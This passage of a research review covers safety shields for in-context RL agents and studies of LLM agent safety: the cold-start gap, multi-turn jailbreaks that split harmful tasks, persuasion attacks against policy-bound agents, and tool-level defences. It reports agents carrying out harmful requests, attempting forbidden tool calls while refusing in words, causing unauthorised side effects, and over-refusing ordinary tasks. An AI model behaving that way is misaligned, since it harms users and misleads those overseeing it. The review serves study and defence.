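and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. For robots with continuous movements, it samples eight actions from the policy and chooses among those. All the networks stay fixed on the new task, but their predictions change because they also read the history.

Suppose the policy is equally likely to take a short route with a predicted cost of 5 or a detour with a predicted cost of 2. If the remaining budget is 6, the shield leaves these probabilities unchanged. If the budget is 3, the short route's weight falls by a factor of $e^{-2}$, and its probability drops from 50% to 12%. SOOPER would have switched to its prior policy at that point, whereas this shield still sometimes allows the short route. The implementation is more lenient than the formula because it multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5 before comparing it with the predicted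 cost.

The table compares SCARED with and without the shield on three tasks. The figures are averages per episode over the whole run.

| Task | Reward, SCARED | Reward, with shield | Cost, SCARED | Cost, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 247.8 | 324.4 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah | 252.8 | 154.3 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

The shield improved both reward and safety on the first two tasks. On HalfCheetah, it reduced the safety cost by 81% but also reduced reward by 39%. Prediction errors were largest on that task, and in about a fifth of the decisions made with safety budget remaining, none of the sampled actions passed the check.

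For the point robot and the car, the shield made the start of the run more dangerous. Its cost was higher than SCARED's at first and fell below it only in the third episode for the point robot and the second for the car. From then on, the shield reduced the average cost by 25% for the point robot (from 4.0 to 2.99) and by 20% for the car (from 2.95 to 2.37). In a separate test that covered a range of budgets and averaged over all episodes, the reductions were only 2.1% and 1.0%. The extra cost in the first episodes probably cancelled most of the later reduction.

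Kwon and colleagues also set the shield a weaker goal than SCARED's. Their constraint limits the average cost over the $K$ episodes, so low-cost later episodes can offset a high-cost first one. Their main theorem bounds how far the gap between the remaining budget and the predicted cost can shrink in a single step, given the errors of the learned models. They state that this does not guarantee safety for the shielded system as a whole. In the tests, the average cost exceeded the budget only when the budget was close to zero, where a small prediction error is enough to exceed it.

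### How much history to train on

A policy trained on short histories can be safer at first but more dangerous later than one trained on long histories. In SafeDarkRoom, Kwon and colleagues trained one shielded policy on sequences of 300 steps (about ten episodes) and another on sequences of 1,500 steps (about fifty episodes).

| Training history | Reward, episode 10 | Cost, episode 10 | Reward, episode 50 | Cost, episode 50 |
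|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 steps | 0.83 | 1.15 | 0.53 | 4.66 |
| 1,500 steps | 0.75 | 2.38 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

The short-history policy had half the other policy's cost at the tenth episode, but more than seven times its cost by the fiftieth. A designer who compared them for only ten episodes would have picked the wrong policy for a longer run.

Limiting the input to the length used in training does not solve this. Kwon and colleagues ran the point robot for 100 episodes and gave it only the latest 1,500 steps, which cover about 20 episodes. Its average cost was 1.7 in episode 20 and 11.5 in episode 100. The car's reward fell from 0.91 in episode 20 to 0.04 in episode 50. This may be because every training run began with an empty record, so a window that starts in the middle of a long run is unfamiliar. Clearing the record periodically might help, but the system would then have to find the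 hazards again.

### A teacher that searches carefully

If a distilled network copies its teacher's accidents, a more careful teacher should produce a safer student. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) replaced the recorded learning algorithm with a program that first searches for the goal or speed limit and then uses what it has found. The program receives only the information the student will have, and it records across episodes where it has been and where it incurred a safety penalty.

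In their version of the dark room, a 13 × 13 grid with 50 hidden obstacles, the teacher tries a new move with probability

$$0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{B}{15},$$

where $B$ is the remaining budget and 15 is the largest budget in training. Otherwise it waits. With a full budget of 15 it always tries a new move, and with 5 left it does so 40% of the time. It never repeats a move that incurred a cost. After finding the goal, it takes the shortest known route without a collision.

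The runners' hidden hazard is a speed limit. The teacher starts slowly and speeds up every 25 steps until it incurs a cost, then returns to the last speed that incurred none. If enough budget remains, it later tests a speed halfway between these two to locate the limit more precisely.

The teacher itself sometimes goes over budget. In the dark room, it must try a move after two waits in a row, even if no budget is left, and it went over budget in about 5% of episodes. On the other tasks, it did so in 7% to 13% of episodes with the best movement controllers. Half of the training histories came from deliberately weaker controllers, which went over budget in up to 33% of episodes. A system that imitated this teacher perfectly would go over budget about as often.

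Varying the teacher's budget also helped in the dark room. When every history started with the largest budget, the student had few examples of how to act on a small one. Drawing a new budget for each history reduced the share of test episodes over budget by 8.5 percentage points, and the student reached the goal more reliably. On the other tasks, the effect on cost was mixed.

### A multiplier that starts at zero

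The distilled student, called Safe AD, reacts to an expensive episode only in ways it learned from its teacher. Kwon and colleagues added a direct correction, A-Lag (short for action-level Lagrangian). An extra part of the network predicts the immediate cost $\hat c(a)$ of each action, and A-Lag makes costly actions less likely:

$$\pi_\lambda(a) \propto \pi(a)\,e^{-\lambda\,\hat c(a)}.$$

After each episode, it adjusts the multiplier according to the actual cost:

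$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \eta\,\frac{C_k - d}{B_{\max}},$$

and keeps the result between zero and a preset maximum. Here $\eta$ is the step size and $B_{\max}$ is the largest budget in the training data, which serves as a fixed scale.

With a budget of 20, and the scale of 50 and step size of 10 used for the car, a first episode with a cost of 45 raises the multiplier from 0 to $10 \times (45-20)/50 = 5$. If the predicted costs of two actions differ by one unit, which is one standard deviation of the cost per step in the training data, the correction multiplies the odds of the higher-cost action by $e^{-5}$, or about 1/148. If the network had favoured that action by three to one, the odds are now about 49 to one against it. If the second episode has a cost of only 10, the multiplier falls to 3.

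The correction accounts for only the next step, so a car speeding towards a hazard incurs no penalty until a collision is about to happen. The multiplier also starts at zero and changes only after an episode ends, so the first attempt at every new task uses the distilled policy without correction.

The results fit this. In all five environments, A-Lag's violation rate and excess cost dropped after the first episode. The multiplier explains only part of the drop, because Safe AD has no multiplier and its cost also fell sharply after the first episode on both running tasks. One episode often reveals the speed limit, and the network can use that information immediately.

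Kwon and colleagues plot the results episode by episode, but their tables average over the whole run, which lasts 50 episodes in the dark room, 20 in the navigation tasks and 10 in the running tasks. Even if every first episode in the dark room exceeded the budget, the average violation rate would rise by only 2 percentage points. The figures below therefore probably understate the risk of a first attempt with A-Lag.

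| Task | Violation rate, Safe AD | Violation rate, A-Lag | Excess cost, Safe AD | Excess cost, A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 22.9% | 18.0% | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Point robot | 13.9% | 13.7% | 4.20 | 3.88 |
| Car | 20.7% | 16.4% | 5.84 | 3.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 12.3% | 15.8% | 2.46 | 1.99 |
| Ant | 35.6% | 18.4% | 2.17 | 2.23 |

### When the measures disagree

On Ant, A-Lag broke the budget about half as often as Safe AD, with violation rates of 0.184 and 0.356, but both had an excess cost of about 2.2. Excess cost is the violation rate multiplied by the average overshoot in episodes that break the budget. The average overshoot was about 12 for A-Lag and about 6 for Safe AD, so $0.184 \times 12$ and $0.356 \times 6$ are nearly equal. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag broke the budget more often than Safe AD, but its average overshoot was smaller, about 13 compared with 20.

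Which system is safer depends on the kind of harm a breach causes. If any breach shuts down a factory line, A-Lag is the better choice on Ant. If damage grows faster than the overshoot, Safe AD may be better because its breaches are smaller. Judged by mean cost alone, A-Lag would have ranked first on both tasks.

The multiplier itself contributed to the large breaches on Ant. With the same network, turning the multiplier on instead of holding it at zero lowered the violation rate from 21.0% to 18.4% but raised the excess cost from 1.56 to 2.23. Kwon and colleagues prove that a larger multiplier never raises the predicted cost of the next step for a given history. But different actions lead to different situations, so the total cost of an episode can still rise.

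A low violation rate may also mean that the system is not doing the task. In the dark room, a different sequence model trained on the same data had the lowest violation rate, 10.8%, but it almost never found the goal. The point robot reached its goal in only about 17% of late episodes with either Safe AD or A-Lag, so its violation rates mostly reflect episodes in which it failed.

A-Lag's advantage also depends on the training data. In the main experiment, its mean cost was lower than Safe AD's in all five environments. When Kwon and colleagues used half as many histories and varied the share from strong teachers, its mean cost was lower in only 16 of 25 combinations. With only weak teachers, its mean cost on Ant was 19.0, compared with 6.2 for Safe AD.

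A system could protect its first episode by carrying over a multiplier from earlier tasks instead of starting at zero. Kwon and colleagues tested fixed multipliers that were chosen on the training tasks and applied from the first step. On Ant, the fixed multiplier was safer than the adaptive one by every measure, with an excess cost of 1.78, but earned about 4% less reward. On the car task it was less safe, with a violation rate of 18.7% against 16.4%. These figures are averages over whole runs, so they do not show how much a fixed multiplier helps in the first episode. A system could also start at the fixed value and then adapt, but they did not test this.

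### Why some first cost is unavoidable

Training on other rooms cannot show the system where the obstacles are in this one. As with the two buttons, the system cannot tell a room with an obstacle straight ahead from a room without one until it steps forward. Training can teach it which squares are more likely to be dangerous, how fast to search and when to stop. This reduces the expected harm from searching but cannot eliminate it if any unknown square might hold an obstacle.

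The original SafeDarkRoom has 25 obstacles on the 80 squares around the starting point. If each square were equally likely to hold one, a system would have a 31% chance of a collision each time it entered a new square. The edge is at least four moves away. A system that walked there in four moves through unknown squares would have 1.25 collisions on average, and only a 22% chance of having none.

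However, a first collision need not put a system over its limit. The system can stand still before its collisions exceed the limit, as the simplest prior policy for SafeDarkRoom does, and get further in the next episode. SCARED and A-Lag train or nudge their networks towards this behaviour, but neither enforces it. In the dark room, the careful teacher exceeded the limit in about 5% of its episodes, while its students did so in 18% and 23%, which suggests that many of the students' violations were avoidable. The comparison is rough because the teacher's figure comes from the training layouts.

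A system has less room to adapt safely when it can detect a speed limit only by breaking it. With a budget of zero, Kwon and colleagues' teacher never tests a higher speed, so it keeps to its slow starting pace in every episode, however high the real limit is.

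## Are language agents less safe at the start of a session?

Language agents also adapt through their history, which consists of the earlier requests, tool calls and replies in a session (one continuous conversation). Most safety tests give a single harmful request to an agent with no history, so they measure safety only on the first task of a session. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) tested later tasks too, and found that agents carry out harmful requests most often at the start of a session and less often after a few ordinary tasks. The paper calls this difference the cold-start safety gap.

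### The SODA benchmark

The SODA (Safety Over Depth for Agents) benchmark has 16 simulated environments, such as a bank account, a hospital portal and a smart home, each with three to eight tools. Each environment has five scenarios, and each scenario has 20 ordinary tasks and five harmful requests, making 400 harmful requests in all. In the bank account, an ordinary task might be to pay an electricity bill, and a harmful request might be to set up recurring payments into a Ponzi scheme. In the smart home, one harmful request is to disable the carbon monoxide detectors.

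The agent uses the tools to complete between 0 and 20 ordinary tasks from the same scenario, then receives the harmful request. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the whole session and judges whether the agent performed the harmful action or intended to. The safety rate is the share of harmful requests for which the agent did neither. Every request appears at every depth (the number of ordinary tasks before it), so differences between depths can't come from easier or harder requests.

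Sun and colleagues ran the test three times on each of seven models with downloadable weights. The table shows the safety rates in percent.

| Model | No earlier task | 1 task | 5 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7 | 38.8 | 55.1 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6 | 46.2 | 53.2 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1 | 45.6 | 57.6 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.1 | 62.2 | 74.8 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1 | 60.2 | 62.8 | 67.4 |
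| Gemma4-4B | 61.8 | 67.7 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| Gemma4-26B | 82.9 | 87.7 | 90.0 | 91.8 |

For both Llama models, about 60% of the improvement came after a single task, while Qwen3-4B hardly improved until the third. The gains range from 9 to 52 percentage points, but they are more similar when measured as a share of the unsafe cases. After twenty tasks, the unsafe share had fallen by roughly half in five models, including the weakest and the strongest, and by about a third in Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-4B. The choice of model still mattered more than the earlier tasks, since Gemma4-26B was safer on its first task than any other model was after twenty.

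### Which part of the history matters

To find the cause, Sun and colleagues replaced parts of the history with random text or left them empty. The table shows safety rates after 20 such turns, averaged over all seven models and individually for three of them.

| History before the harmful request | Average | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 5.7 | 44.1 | 53.1 |
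| Ordinary requests, the agent's own replies | 72.2 | 57.8 | 72.5 | 67.4 |
| Ordinary requests, short agreeable replies | 81.3 | 90.5 | 71.2 | 72.1 |
| Ordinary requests, random replies | 84.5 | 91.7 | 85.2 | 75.8 |
| Ordinary requests, empty replies | 71.4 | 49.9 | 72.5 | 59.9 |
| Random requests, the agent's own replies | 63.6 | 60.5 | 59.7 | 72.7 |
| Empty requests, the agent's own replies | 61.9 | 42.0 | 56.7 | 67.5 |
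| Random text on both sides | 62.1 | 70.4 | 37.8 | 77.2 |
| Empty on both sides | 53.9 | 22.0 | 36.1 | 65.3 |

Adding ordinary requests to an otherwise empty history raised the average by 17 points, while adding the agent's own replies raised it by 8. Sun and colleagues conclude that the requests are the main cause of the improvement, which is true on average but not for every model. Qwen3.5-9B was safer after twenty turns of random text than after twenty real tasks. When both sides of the conversation were random or empty, both Qwen3 models became less safe than with no history.

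The high scores with agreeable or random replies are partly misleading, because those histories also taught some agents to stop using their tools. This prevents harmful actions such as draining a bank account, but also useful ones such as paying a bill. With agreeable replies, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on an ordinary tool-use test fell from 79% to 50%.

Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary tasks activate an "agent persona" that makes the model more cautious. None of the experiments tests this hypothesis directly, and it also has to explain why random text works so well on some models. Another possibility is that a harmful request stands out more after a series of ordinary ones, which would fit the larger effect of the requests.

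They also recorded the models' hidden states, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, at the first word of each reply to a harmful request. After these were reduced to two dimensions, a straight line separated safe from unsafe outcomes with over 90% accuracy. For Qwen3-4B, always guessing "safe" would have been right only about 59% of the time, so the hidden states contain information about the outcome. With no earlier tasks, most requests fell on the unsafe side of the line, and many of the same requests moved to the safe side as the number of earlier tasks grew.

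The outcome is therefore largely predictable before the agent writes anything. But a model about to refuse probably has a different hidden state from one about to call a tool, whatever the reason for refusing, so the shift does not explain why history helps. Researchers could test whether the shift causes the safer behaviour by moving the hidden state artificially and checking whether the agent then refuses. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes using such measurements to detect harmful sessions as they develop.

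### Warm-up as a remedy

Sun and colleagues recommend having an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before users interact with it, and keeping those tasks in its history. On SODA, five tasks produced about three-quarters of the average improvement that twenty did.

Warm-up also helped on two other sets of harmful tasks. On AgentHarm, which has 176 openly harmful tasks, twenty warm-up tasks raised the safety rate by about 23 points on average. On the 2,000 tasks of Agent-SafetyBench, the gain was only about 8 points, and even after warm-up the agents were unsafe in nearly half the cases. Sun and colleagues note that the harm in Agent-SafetyBench is often implicit or borderline, and that its judge is stricter. Either difference could reduce the gain, and the experiment does not separate them. If the gain was smaller mainly because the harm was less obvious, warm-up helps less when danger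 is harder to recognize.

Warm-up with the agent's own replies had little effect on its usefulness. On two tests of ordinary tool use, average accuracy changed by less than one point, and individual models ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 8. For operators who find this warm-up too expensive, Sun and colleagues suggest inserting ordinary requests with empty replies. But on AgentHarm, that version lowered Qwen3.5-9B's safety rate from 65% to 49%, so operators would have to test it on their own model first.

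Real warm-up also has practical drawbacks. Some of SODA's ordinary tasks involve paying bills or deleting files, so an operator would need a simulated copy of the tools to run them without side effects. The extra history takes up space in the agent's input for the rest of the session.

### Safety prompts, refusal examples and fine-tuning

A safety prompt did nearly as well as warm-up for most models. Sun and colleagues added two sentences to the agent's standing instructions, telling it to prioritize user safety and refuse harmful requests. They stress that this did not close the gap, since Qwen3-4B's safety rate still rose from 68.9% to 86.9% over twenty tasks. But with no earlier tasks, the prompt brought five of the seven models within 4 points of the safety rate they reached after twenty tasks without it. Qwen3.5-9B did better with the prompt than with warm-up, and its gap almost disappeared.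 Only Llama-3.1-8B needed earlier tasks, as its safety rate was 14.8% on the first task and 80.4% after one ordinary task. For most of these models, the prompt is the easier first step, and combining it with warm-up works better than either alone.

Showing the agent examples of refusals gave higher but less reliable safety. After twenty harmful requests paired with refusals, the models scored 90% to 99% on SODA, but on AgentHarm the same examples lowered Qwen3-30B's safety rate from 63% to 22%. They also made most models refuse ordinary tasks more often. Llama-3.1-8B went from refusing none of these tasks to refusing about 15% after twenty examples.

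Fine-tuning, or further training of the model's parameters, had the largest effect on safety in the first task. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 18,749 examples of refusals and ordinary tool use, which raised its first-task safety rate on SODA from 44.1% to 91.4%. But the model's accuracy on a test of multi-step tool use fell from 64% to 17%, which suggests that much of the safety gain may have come from avoiding tools.

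Fine-tuning also reversed the gap. The trained model's safety rate fell to 82.4% after five ordinary tasks and was 86.2% after twenty. This result suggests the cold-start gap depends on how a model was trained, although Sun and colleagues call it structural. If most training examples put the harmful request first, the model may have learned to refuse best in that position.

### What the gap does and does not measure

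SODA measures whether an agent obeys a user who asks for something harmful. It does not measure accidents, such as deleting the wrong folder with an unfamiliar tool while trying to help, and a model could become better at refusing harmful requests without becoming more careful.

The warm-up tasks also come from the same scenario as the harmful request and use the same tools, so it is unclear whether tasks in an email program would make an agent safer in a bank account. When the tools are new to the agent, the warm-up tasks are its first attempts at using them, and its mistakes could do harm.

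Sun and colleagues did not test any closed frontier models, citing cost, lack of access to hidden states, and providers' filters, which could block a request before the model responds. The gap appeared in all four model families they tested, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one developer's training. But one differently trained model, the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, had the opposite pattern.

No direct replication seems to have appeared yet. The closest test on closed models is Jordan's (2026) *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, which studied nine chat models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google without tools. In one set of questions, Jordan asked for a negative opinion, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. Answering one harmless factual question first made all nine models less willing to give an opinion, by 17.8 points on average. On requests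 from public refusal benchmarks, the same kind of warm-up had no effect or slightly increased compliance. These results do not show that an earlier harmless exchange makes a closed model safer.

### Sessions in which safety gets worse

Many other studies find that models become less safe as a conversation goes on. In most of them, the earlier turns are part of an attack. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026), a second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing for harmful advice. Three open models gave safe answers 85% to 100% of the time in their first reply, but only 15% to 44% of the time in their 51st. One of them, Gemma4-26B, which was the safest model on SODA, fell from 85% to 15% on a request for medical advice. The study used only two harmful prompts and no tools, but the drop is large. This result doesn't contradict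 SODA, because the earlier turns there were ordinary tasks, without the pressure and partial concessions of an attack.

Attackers can also split a harmful task into steps that look harmless on their own. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafer in Many Turns*, found that this made agents with tools substantially less safe. *Helpful to a Fault* reports that agents completed more illicit tasks from AgentHarm when an automated attacker planned the steps and adapted to the agents' replies than when given a single prompt. In both cases, the earlier turns serve the harmful goal, whereas SODA's ordinary tasks are unrelated to it.

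Some of the disagreement may come from what researchers count. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) reports that unsafe behaviour by Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 12% with one turn to 41% over full sessions, and by GPT-4o from 5% to 22%. More turns also give an attacker more chances. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of obeying a harmful request at the start of a session and a 5% chance each time after that. It gets safer per request, as on SODA, but the chance that it obeys at least one of ten harmful requests is

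$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.95^9 \approx 43\%.$$

More chances do not explain the whole increase, though. In the same benchmark, GPT-4o's unsafe rate was 22% when the attacker could adapt to its replies and 11% when the attacker could not.

A difference in average success rates can also come mainly from one kind of attack. In a test of agents that authorize payments, *APort Vault* (2026) reports that attacks built around a forged receipt succeeded in 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts. Most other kinds of attack gained little or nothing from the extra turns.

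Input length alone has no consistent effect on refusal rates. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added up to 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated material to AgentHarm tasks. With random text, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell steeply from about 80%. GPT-5 kept refusing most requests. Some models also became much worse at harmless tasks, so a higher refusal rate may partly reflect confusion.

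One result is harder to reconcile with SODA because the earlier task was ordinary and unrelated to the attack. In *TACT-Bench*, Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as customer-service agents for a shop. A simulated customer tried to persuade the agent to break the shop's written policy and kept trying after refusals. In one version, the customer first asked for something permitted, such as naming another person to collect an order, then pressed for something forbidden, such as moving a gift-card balance to a new email address.

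The average failure rate was 39% without the permitted task and 56% with it. The rate rose for all six models, including from 28% to 42% for Claude Opus 4.8. A failure means taking a forbidden action or not reaching the permitted outcome, so some failures may be excessive caution. Spreading the attack over more turns without the unrelated task did not have the same effect, and sending the policy again before the attack did not help. Hashemi Rad and colleagues think the first task builds trust, but that too is a hypothesis. The two sets of attacks were also not identical, although they covered the same 17 kinds of situation.

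SODA and this experiment differ in their models, how persistent the user is and how obvious the harm is. Disabling a carbon monoxide detector is obviously dangerous, whereas moving a gift-card balance is wrong only because the policy forbids it. Ordinary tasks may make an obviously harmful request stand out but make a plausible fraud look routine. Researchers could test this by giving the same agents both kinds of request after the same ordinary tasks. Until someone does, operators worried mainly about fraud by plausible customers have little reason to expect warm-up to help and some reason to fear it will do harm.

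## How can a language agent stay safe with unfamiliar tools?

An agent can do harm even when nobody is attacking it, because it may not know everything a tool does. Suppose a user asks an agent to copy some photos from a laptop to a team's shared folder. The agent has a new tool called sync, with the description "keeps two folders up to date". The tool makes the shared folder identical to the one on the laptop, so the agent's first call copies the photos but also deletes all the team's files that aren't in the laptop's folder.

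### What the agent brings to the first call

The agent has some protection from the start. Its training text probably included manuals for sync programs that delete files, so it may suspect the danger. Its operator may also have written a rule such as "never delete files without asking", but the rule helps only if the agent realises that sync deletes files. Training to refuse harmful requests helps little, because the request is harmless.

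A tool's description could state whether the tool is risky to call. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools, lets a provider label a tool as read-only or destructive, but these labels are advisory. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained add-ons for small models to ask for confirmation before risky calls. An add-on trained without the labels relied on tool names and lost much of this habit on new tools. An agent trained that way might ask before calling a tool named "delete" but not before calling a risky one named "sync". One of the paper's training recipes therefore includes the labels in the tool descriptions.

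A provider can still omit a label or give a false one. *ToolGuardian* (2026) cites evidence that malicious tools can be hard to tell from harmless ones by their descriptions alone. It recommends vetting each tool before an agent can use it, then authorising each call separately.

Even a clear description may not be enough, because a model that refuses a request in words may still attempt the action. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools described as accessing sensitive data, then made requests the models should have refused. With a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final reply 266 times, but in 211 of those cases it had also attempted the forbidden call. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7% of its refusals.

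Written safety instructions helped all six models. Telling them to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool raised the share of runs with no forbidden call from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude. Some of this gain may come from the models using tools less. For DeepSeek V3.2, the share rose from 21% to 38% overall, but only from 14% to 19% among runs with at least one tool call. Without the instructions, Claude led mostly because it avoided tools, making no calls in 74% of runs.

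### Trying the tool first

An agent could find out what sync does by experimenting before it starts the task. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents explore without a task. They gave each agent up to 100 steps in three text-based simulations: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. For each environment, they listed facts worth discovering, such as places and usable objects, and measured the share the agent found. The agent then summarised what it had learned, and a fixed small model, Qwen3-4B, used the summary to do a task.

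Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% of the facts on average, and its notes raised the small model's success rate by 8.6 percentage points. GPT-4.1 found about half, and its notes raised the rate by 2 points. The open models found less than a third, and their notes made the small model slightly worse at its tasks. With only ten steps of exploration, even a model trained to explore produced notes that hurt performance. Incomplete notes about a tool can mislead. For example, an agent that tries sync only on an empty destination may note that it copies files without learning what it does to files already there.

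Training on tasks alone also discourages exploration. It cut the share of facts that Qwen3-4B found from 28.5% to 18.8%. Ye and colleagues instead alternated task practice with exploration practice. The resulting model succeeded on 77.2% of tasks without exploring first and 79.5% when it explored first. After task practice alone, the corresponding rates were 73.9% and 73.5%.

These figures measure success and don't account for harm. If an agent explores by running sync on the real shared folder, it loses real files before it learns that the tool deletes them, so it has to experiment somewhere else.

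Li and colleagues, who showed that splitting a harmful task over several turns makes agents less safe, also built a defence that experiments in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the tools where mistakes do no damage. Their method, ToolShield, has four steps:

1. The agent reads the new tool's documentation, works out how each function could do harm, and writes test requests, including some that combine the new tool with tools it already has.
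2. It carries out the requests in the sandbox, which records every call and whether the agent refused.
3. It summarises each run and turns the summary into a safety lesson.
4. It adds the lesson to a list, uses it to improve an existing entry, or skips it if the list already covers the point.

The finished list goes into the agent's input whenever it works with the tool. For sync, one sandbox test might ask the agent to sync an empty folder to an archive. The archive's files would disappear, and the lesson might be to compare the two folders first and ask before removing anything. The agent would then have this lesson before its first real call.

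On 365 harmful tasks spread over several turns, ToolShield reduced the rate at which agents completed them by 30 percentage points on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 72% to 22%. Lessons the agent wrote from the documentation alone, without running tests, helped less. ToolShield's lessons did not make Claude refuse any of 170 harmless tasks, and its success rate on them fell by only about one percentage point. A separate test in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* found a similar benefit, a drop from 84% to 55% across six models.

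All these tests used harmful requests. Learning that sync deletes files could also prevent an accident, but the experiments do not show how often it would.

### Do lessons about one tool protect against another?

In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) let three defences learn from the same 55 harmful tasks with file-system tools, then tested them on eight other sets of tools, including a database, a command line and several websites. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that three small open models completed with no defence, with ToolShield, and with ReDiR, the method the paper proposes.

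| Model | Tools | No defence | ToolShield | ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | File system | 75.7% | 66.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Eight unseen sets | 59.0% | 51.9% | 6.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | File system | 78.6% | 54.3% | 0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Eight unseen sets | 41.0% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | File system | 75.7% | 57.1% | 12.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Eight unseen sets | 63.4% | 49.2% | 6.8% |

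ToolShield was about as weak on unseen tools as on the file system. For Qwen3.5-9B, it removed 12% of the successful attacks in both cases. The lessons carried over, but these small models made little use of them in either setting. The test also didn't let ToolShield explore each new tool before use, which is its main advantage.

ReDiR trains an add-on instead of writing lessons. The add-on compresses the session so far into eight vectors (lists of numbers) and feeds them to the unchanged model before each action. To create the training examples, Dai and colleagues state a harmful goal openly, so that the model recognizes the goal and stops. They then train the add-on to produce the same response when the goal is spread over several harmless-looking turns.

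This ability carried over to tools the add-on had never seen. With the add-on, the agent refused none of the 30 harmless tasks with unseen tools, although a method that wrongly refused 5% of the time would also refuse none of them about one time in five. The ability carried over less well to another kind of danger. On AgentDojo, where attacks are hidden in the text that a tool returns, ReDiR lowered the success rate of attacks on Qwen3.5-9B only from 20.7% to 13.1%.

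ReDiR can help on the first call to a new tool because it doesn't need an earlier mistake with that tool. But it has learned to recognise when a user has a harmful goal, and the user who wants to copy photos doesn't have one.

### Stopping when unsure

An agent that cannot test sync could decline to use it. This is a practical version of the option to abstain in Plaut's theory. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, including Plaut, studied it in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025). They tested 12 model configurations on 144 tasks in which the user meant no harm but left out something important. For example, one user asks the agent to grant delivery access to Alice Smith without making clear which person that is. Another language model simulated the tools, and a third scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

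The researchers compared three prompts. The first did not mention quitting, and the second told the agent it could quit at any time. The third told the agent it must quit if it could not rule out negative consequences for any of its possible next actions, or if it needed more information to act safely.

Permission alone raised the safety score by 0.17 on average, while the explicit conditions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. These averages hide large differences between models:

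| Model | Safety, no mention of quitting | Safety, explicit conditions | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness, whereas the open ones gained only about 0.15 in safety, and several hardly ever quit. Claude abandoned 72% of its tasks and remained almost as helpful, probably because many of those tasks were going badly anyway. Its helpfulness score was only about 1 out of 3 to begin with. The tasks were also chosen to be risky, and quitting would reduce helpfulness more in ordinary work, where most tasks are safe to finish.

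Ambiguous instructions are a good reason for an agent to stop and ask the user. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and counted side effects that the user had not authorised, such as a change to the wrong item. These occurred in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks and in an average of 8.4% of runs on tasks with other kinds of trap. But small models may need to be trained specifically to ask. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, none of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant.

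Quitting can prevent harm the first time an agent uses a tool, provided the agent knows it is unsure. If it believes sync only copies files, it sees no reason to stop. The third prompt can help by changing the question from "do I see a danger?" to "can I rule one out?". With sync, the agent can't rule one out until it has read the full documentation or looked at what is in the shared folder.

### Caution about wording and caution about permission

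An agent that stops at anything that sounds dangerous is safe but not very useful. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, tested whether agents can tell a risky-sounding task from one they have no permission to do. They wrote four versions of each task with the same tools and similar steps. For sync, the versions might be:

- an ordinary task, such as syncing photos to an empty drive;
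- a task that sounds risky but is authorised, such as wiping an old copy whose owner has approved its deletion;
- a task that sounds routine but is forbidden, such as syncing to an archive that, as the agent discovers along the way, belongs to another team;
- an openly harmful task, such as destroying the other team's archive.

An agent that had learned a general rule about permission would change its behaviour when the permission changed and ignore the tone of the request. Most agents did not do this. The table shows five of the 17 systems that Yang and colleagues tested.

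| System | Risky-sounding authorised tasks completed | Routine-sounding forbidden tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, refusals removed | 90.2% | 66.4% |

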